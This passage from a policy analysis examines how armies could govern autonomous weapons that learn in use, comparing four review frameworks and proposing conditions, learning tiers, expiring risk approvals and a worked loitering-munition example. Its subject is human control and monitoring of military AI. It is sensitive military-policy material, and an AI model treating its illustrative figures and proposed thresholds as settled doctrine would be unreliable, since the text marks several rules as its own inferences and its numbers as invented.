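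The reply doesn't make that official a war criminal. Accepting a risk is different from intending a death, and even a careful approval can go wrong. The reply may justify dismissal, discipline or a public inquiry, though some victims' families will find these inadequate.

The state's responsibility is easier to establish because it doesn't depend on finding one guilty person. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation if they violate the law. It could still argue that a reasonable mistake was no violation, and pay the driver's family nothing. However, if a party to the protocol fielded a munition that could learn to attack targets no review had covered, it may have breached Article 36, regardless of what the commander knew at the time.

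## What a framework for self-learning weapons would have to contain

An official responsible for letting a weapon learn needs to know which conditions to attach to the approval. Nine conditions seem necessary. The table shows how far four existing frameworks cover them: the American safety standard, the American directive on autonomous weapons, the British directive on military AI, and the legal review of new weapons. "Covered" means an army could apply the rule to a weapon that changes itself. "Partly" usually means the framework sets a general duty but leaves out the number, date or named person needed to put it into practice.

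| Need | MIL-STD-882E | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 | Article 36 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of what may change | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| Fixed limits on behaviour | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Control of training data | Partly | Partly | Covered | Absent |
| Triggers for new tests and legal review | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Monitoring in use | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent |
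| Rollback to an earlier version | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| Control of versions across a fleet | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Risk acceptance that expires | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Incident reporting | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent |

These ratings are judgements, and a more generous reader could raise a few. JSP 936 rates highest, mainly because it puts all data that shapes an AI's output under configuration control. None of the four sets a time limit on an official's acceptance of risk. The nearest American precedent is the counter-drone memo, which, according to ExecutiveGov, provides for time-limited approvals.

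Civilian work fills some of the gaps. The FDA's change plans would cover the first row, since they list each permitted change. The general AI risk frameworks from the standards bodies NIST and ISO treat risk management as continuous, but *CENTRY* (2026) points out that they don't infer risk from how a system behaves. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes assurance that runs from design through operation to later changes, but its case study of a nuclear inspection robot covers only the design stage, and the paper leaves learning components to future work. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) is developing risk tools for the whole life of AI-enabled weapons, but the project is due to end in June 2028 (PRIO, *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*).

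### The closest published proposals

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They break risk into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (who and what is within its reach), vulnerability (what makes them easy to harm) and response (the measures that reduce harm). For the loitering munition, the hazard is a recogniser that mistakes lorries for tanks, and the exposure is the traffic on the road below. Separating the two is useful because exposure can rise without any change in the weapon, for example when refugees start using the road. The paper lists adaptive learning among the hazards because it makes a weapon's behaviour less predictable.

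The paper's illustrative risk matrix is too coarse for this purpose. Its lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 20%, so learning could raise the munition's rate of wrongful attacks from 2 in 10,000 missions to 1 in 10 without changing the risk rating. That rating would be "low" even for the worst severity. The Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* has the same weakness because its "very unlikely" band covers roughly 0 to 20%. Blanchard and colleagues present their matrix only as a starting point, and an army could keep the finer American bands.

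Their best idea for a self-learning weapon is to adjust the rating for the strength of the evidence. An event with a low estimated probability and weak evidence can be rated the same as one in the next band up with strong evidence. On the American scale, this would move the munition's probability from Remote to Occasional and its risk from Serious to High. Old tests are weaker evidence once a weapon has learned, so it could need a more senior official's approval before it had hurt anyone. This application to learning is an inference, but it follows naturally from the method.

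Blanchard and colleagues also borrow a formula from legal theory for deciding how much risk a community should tolerate:

*W* = (*I* × *a*) / (*C* × *b*)

*I* measures how far the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and *C* measures how much the military benefit matters in the case at hand. The general weights of the two are *a* and *b*. A higher *W* favours protecting the principle. If the weights are equal and *C* is 4, *W* rises from 1 to 4 when the weapon's learning raises *I* from 4 to 16. The paper proposes no real numbers, because states have not agreed on any, and calls for an international forum to settle how much risk is tolerable. It also leaves monitoring and verification for later, so the method can rate a weapon on a given day but doesn't determine when to rate it again.

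*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* deals with that problem more directly. It describes online learning as "internal drift" and requires assurance work to continue after fielding. Before approval, the developer must write down how the programme will monitor the system, manage modifications and versions, and handle incidents. Reassessment follows at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unexpected risk. But by design, the framework sets no acceptable level of risk and assigns no roles. It also doesn't specify the length of the intervals, so an army could comply with scheduled reassessments a year apart.

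The most specific treatment of learning comes from a study for the US Navy. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, and sorted the remaining 565 into 13 categories, each concern worded as a question. Developers can turn a question into a contract requirement, and commanders can use it as a checklist before a mission. Several questions bear directly on learning:

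- Are the people accountable for the weapon the only ones who can authorise changes caused by incoming data?
- Can the weapon learn without changing its behaviour until a person has evaluated what it learnt?
- Can it notify the commander when it alters its own code?
- If new sensor data could overwrite the original software, do the test plans provide for repeating the tests?
- Do the approval documents record what would make the approval invalid?

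The study doesn't rank its questions, because their importance depends on the mission. A "no" answer doesn't bar the weapon, since a commander can accept the risk. The study also acknowledges that requiring detailed operating logs may be impossible for disposable drones, which is a serious problem for a one-way munition.

These proposals provide a way to rate risk, a cycle for reassessing it and a good list of questions. An army would still have to decide how much a weapon may change before someone must check it, and when it is no longer allowed to learn.

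### Filling in the nine needs

**What may change.** The framework needs a list of what may change in the weapon, modelled on medical change plans. It also needs the rule from Stumborg and colleagues that only accountable people may authorise changes in the field. The list should name the parts that may change and treat everything else as fixed, though this is an inference. An entry such as "The filter that vetoes attacks may learn" is specific enough to test. A language-model agent's stored notes should count as one of the parts.

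**Fixed limits.** In a June 2026 letter asking Hegseth about the ordered rewrite of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego credits the existing directive with keeping autonomous weapons within geographic limits and making it possible to terminate them. The letter is a useful short statement of what a rewrite could lose (Gallego 2026). Runtime assurance can enforce such limits. By inference, the learning software should also be unable to edit the limits or the program that enforces them.

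**Training data.** Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the developer has documented who created, changed and received the data, and has kept every earlier version. For a weapon, the same should apply to combat recordings. Because the enemy can stage scenes, it seems sensible to require people to label each recording independently before the weapon can learn from it to attack something new. No framework in the table requires this.

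**Versions across a fleet.** The assurance framework calls for checks that each deployment uses the correct configuration, and the Pentagon's software instruction already requires records of models, versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk. Some of this work can be automated. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, describes a tool called the Evidential Tool Bus that produces a time-stamped assurance record after each patch. So far the tool has been validated only in civilian settings. Records alone don't make a hundred separately trained recognisers manageable, so an army should let them diverge only where its tests cover every version that could result. This rule is an inference from the number of versions that would need testing.

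**Triggers.** The assurance framework specifies when to reassess a weapon, but not how to measure the change in it. The best available method is probably to test the approved and changed versions on the same recordings of vehicles and compare what each would attack. If the changed version would attack anything that the approved one would not, both testers and a lawyer should review the difference. This trigger is also an inference.

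**Monitoring and incident reporting.** Existing frameworks support monitoring and incident reporting in general terms. For a weapon that learns, the approval should also name the person who monitors the results and assign enough people to investigate a random sample of strikes. One confirmed attack on civilians should stop learning across the fleet until investigators know the cause, because pausing learning usually does little harm. These details are inferences, though the assurance framework calls for a prompt response to incidents.

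**Rollback.** Stumborg and colleagues ask what a weapon can do when it loses contact, including whether it can abort, go home, or refrain from attacking targets that no person selected. They don't ask whether it can restore its last approved software. The weapon should carry a copy of that software, and the approval should state who may order a rollback.

**Risk acceptance should expire automatically.** *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a responsible official could not authorise an AI agent that changes through learning unless there were measures to limit and revoke its authority. It treats the agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk, not as an excuse for failing to manage it. The paper is about AI agents in general, but its definition includes autonomous weapons. Its argument supports permission that someone can withdraw. Automatic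 expiry goes further, and is worth adding because withdrawal depends on someone noticing a problem.

The official can derive the expiry point from the harm they are prepared to risk. Let *r*₀ be the weapon's normal rate of wrongful attacks and *r*₁ the highest rate that its tests have failed to rule out. If the official will accept at most *B* additional wrongful attacks, on average, from learning that goes as badly as the tests allow, permission should lapse after

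*M* = *B* / (*r*₁ − *r*₀) missions.

For a munition with a normal rate of 2 in 10,000 and a tested ceiling of 1 in 1,000, accepting one additional attack allows 1,250 missions. A fleet that flies 100 missions a day would reach that number in under two weeks, and one that flies 500 a day in two and a half days. A deadline set only in days would therefore allow a busy fleet to do far more harm. No formula can determine *B*, which is a moral and political judgement, but the official would at least have to write it down.

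### Sorting uses into tiers

One set of conditions for all learning would be too strict for an autopilot or too lax for a target recogniser. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a highly unpredictable component may still be acceptable if its actual impact is negligible, which is a reason to treat parts of a weapon separately. The tiers below are an inference from that idea.

In the "live" tier, what the weapon learns takes effect during operations. In the "held" tier, the weapon may collect data and even compute an update, but its behaviour stays the same until people have tested and released the change. Stumborg and colleagues ask about this arrangement. In the "barred" tier, the weapon has no means of learning a function, and only people can rewrite it.

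| What learns | Within a range that testers have tried at its worst | Beyond that range |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation and flight | Live | Held |
| Tracking a vehicle already chosen | Live | Held |
| Target recognition | Live | Held |
| The decision to attack | Held | Barred |

Navigation can keep learning in use if fixed limits keep the munition at heights and camera angles at which testers have tried the recogniser. Learning in the tracker is slightly more dangerous than it looks, because a tracker that learns to follow a tank through smoke may also learn to accept a poorer match between successive images, and so jump to a bus in the next lane. Testers can set the matching rule to its loosest permitted value and run the tracker on recordings of mixed traffic. If the tracker stays on the tank often enough, stricter settings should be at least as safe in this respect.

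For target recognition, the live tier includes a filter that can only veto attacks, or a minimum attack score that can move only between tested values. It excludes a recogniser that can learn new targets, because nobody can find and test the worst version of it.

The decision to attack means the rules that apply after the munition has recognised a tank, such as whether to dive when people are standing nearby or the crew may be surrendering. Tests can show how often the munition breaks such a rule, but commanders and lawyers have to decide whether the rule is right. A person should therefore approve even a small learned change before it takes effect. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the revised American targeting doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them, so testers can't yet check a weapon's learning against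 them.

### Approving the loitering munition

Suppose an army wants the munition's autopilot and veto filter to learn in flight. The change plan puts both in the live tier, puts retraining of the recogniser in the held tier, and bars the munition from learning its attack rules.

The testers first need the worst filter the munition could learn, which is one that vetoes every real tank and no civilian vehicle, so the munition keeps searching until its time runs out. The designers set the search limit so that even with this filter the munition would pass about four civilian vehicles per mission, compared with two normally. In 10,000 simulated missions with this filter, the munition makes four wrongful attacks, which puts the true rate below 1 in 1,000 missions with 95% confidence. The probability rating is therefore Remote and the risk Serious, so an official at program executive officer level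 may accept the risk with the formal agreement of the users' representative.

The legal reviewer approves any filter that the munition could learn, but only with the tested recogniser. The official then signs an approval containing these conditions:

| Event | Who is told | What happens at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 missions or 30 days have passed | The accepting official | Learning stops until the official renews permission |
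| The munition loses its link | The crew | Learning pauses for the rest of that flight |
| The heat sensor repeatedly finds engines where the recogniser finds no tank | The unit commander and the developer | Recordings go to the developer, and the munition may not attack these objects |
| The fleet makes one confirmed attack on a civilian vehicle | The commander, the official and the legal adviser | Learning stops across the fleet |
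| It makes a second within the same 1,250 missions | The same people | The fleet returns to the previous approved version or stops flying |

The numbers are invented, but the last two conditions have a statistical basis. At the normal rate of 2 in 10,000, the fleet has a 22% chance of at least one wrongful attack in 1,250 missions and less than a 3% chance of two or more. A single wrongful attack could easily be bad luck, so it justifies a pause rather than a withdrawal. The rule can't replace the sequential test, because even if the rate rose to 10 in 10,000, there would be only a 36% chance of two or more wrongful attacks in that many missions, and assessors might not find them all.

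### Responding to the tyres

On the fifth day, the enemy covers its tanks with tyres. The munitions' heat sensors still detect the engines, but the recogniser ignores the unfamiliar shapes. The condition in the approval then takes effect. The unit commander learns that the munitions are missing some tanks and can use another weapon against them, and the developer starts to receive about 20 recordings a day.

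The army does not allow the munition to attack on the basis of engine heat alone, or to use any recogniser that it has computed for itself. The munition can still fly, search for ordinary tanks and learn to spare more civilian vehicles.

On the thirteenth day, the fleet reaches 1,250 missions and its permission to learn lapses, so the filter stops changing. It is allowed to keep what it has learnt because the first tests covered the worst possible filter. The test team compares the current munitions with the approved version and finds no attack that the approved version would not have made. It recommends renewal, and the official agrees. If the official had wanted to renew repeatedly without new tests, the rule about weak evidence would have raised the risk to High and passed the decision to the service's acquisition executive.

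After ten days, the developer has collected 200 pictures of tanks covered with tyres. People label them using separate reconnaissance images, since the enemy could have put heaters and tyres on decoys. They also gather pictures of garages, scrapyards and farm lorries carrying tyres, so that the new recogniser doesn't learn that tyres mean tanks.

The testers must now decide how many lorries the new version has to pass without attacking. Suppose that one civilian vehicle in ten near the front is a lorry carrying tyres. In the worst case, a munition that passes four civilian vehicles per mission will meet an average of 0.4 of these lorries and 3.6 other vehicles. If the error rate for the other vehicles is still 1 in 10,000, they account for 0.36 wrongful attacks per 1,000 missions. Keeping the total below 1 per 1,000 missions leaves 0.64 for the lorries, so the munition may attack no more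 than 1.6 in 1,000 of them. To show this with 95% confidence, it must attack none in about 1,870 independent encounters. A test with 299 lorries would be much easier to arrange, but could only rule out an error rate of 1 in 100, which would allow 4 wrongful attacks per 1,000 missions on these lorries alone.

The first candidate attacks five of the 1,870 lorries, so the army withholds it. The developer retrains the recogniser with more pictures of lorries. The second candidate attacks none and passes the regression tests on older cases such as tanks in snow. The testers also repeat the 10,000 missions with the worst filter, because the earlier results came from the previous recogniser.

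The lawyer receives the results because the new version attacks objects that the approved one ignored. It still attacks only tanks, and the tests show no added risk to civilians, so the lawyer may decide that a short written update to the original review is enough. It is important that a lawyer makes that decision, not the programme office. The official then approves the new recogniser for one district with little farm traffic, a few units receive it first, and a new count of 1,250 missions begins.

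Suppose the work takes ten days of collection, two of labelling and training, three of testing and one of review and approval. The munition would then be unable to find the disguised tanks for 16 days. Against an enemy that changes its camouflage every 35 days, it would be out of date 46% of the time. That is a serious drawback, and anyone who favours a framework like this should admit it. But abolishing the final review and approval would save only one day and reduce the figure to 43%. If reconnaissance flights halved the picture collection time, it would fall to 31%. An army in a hurry should probably work on faster collection first.

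If one of the new munitions later hits a lorry, learning stops across the fleet and the report goes to every unit that uses the new recogniser. The commander can restrict the recogniser's use without first proving that it was at fault. The army can reconstruct the decision only if the munition transmitted its filter's state before it dived, so a munition whose link is too weak for that should fly with learning switched off.

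### How the other positions would move the tiers

People who would freeze learning, bound it or ban it could all use these tiers, but would assign functions to them differently.

| What learns | Freeze before use | Bound in advance | Ban learning about targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and flight | Held | Live within tested limits | Live within tested limits |
| Tracking a chosen vehicle | Held | Live within tested limits | Probably live within tested limits |
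| A filter that only vetoes attacks | Held | Live | Live if the treaty exempts it |
| Recognition of new targets | Held | Held, or live where no civilians can be present | Barred on board, though developers may retrain it |
| The decision to attack | Held | Held | Barred |

A supporter of freezing would object most to the live filter, because an investigator might be unable to reproduce the version that failed to save a lorry driver. The army could instead release a tested filter to the whole fleet every week. Updates would be somewhat slower, but every crew would know which filter it was using.

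Someone who prefers limits might want to allow more than the tiers do in places without civilians. If exposure is close to zero, as it might be for an armed underwater drone in a closed military zone, a recogniser that learns badly will mostly waste ammunition. This is the strongest case for letting a weapon learn new targets by itself, but it depends on the zone staying empty. A fixed limit that keeps the drone inside the zone doesn't stop fishing boats or friendly crews from entering it.

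Supporters of a ban would accept retraining by a developer but distrust the held tier on board the weapon. If a munition can compute a new recogniser but isn't allowed to use it, changing one software setting may be enough to let it. They would want armies to leave the learning program off the weapon. An army that adopted the tiers as policy could do the same without losing much, since the developer needs only the recordings. But national policy can allow waivers, as Directive 3000.09 does for its senior reviews, and a commander who is losing tanks to an enemy hidden under tyres would have a strong reason to ask for one. A treaty could rule out such waivers for the states that joined it.
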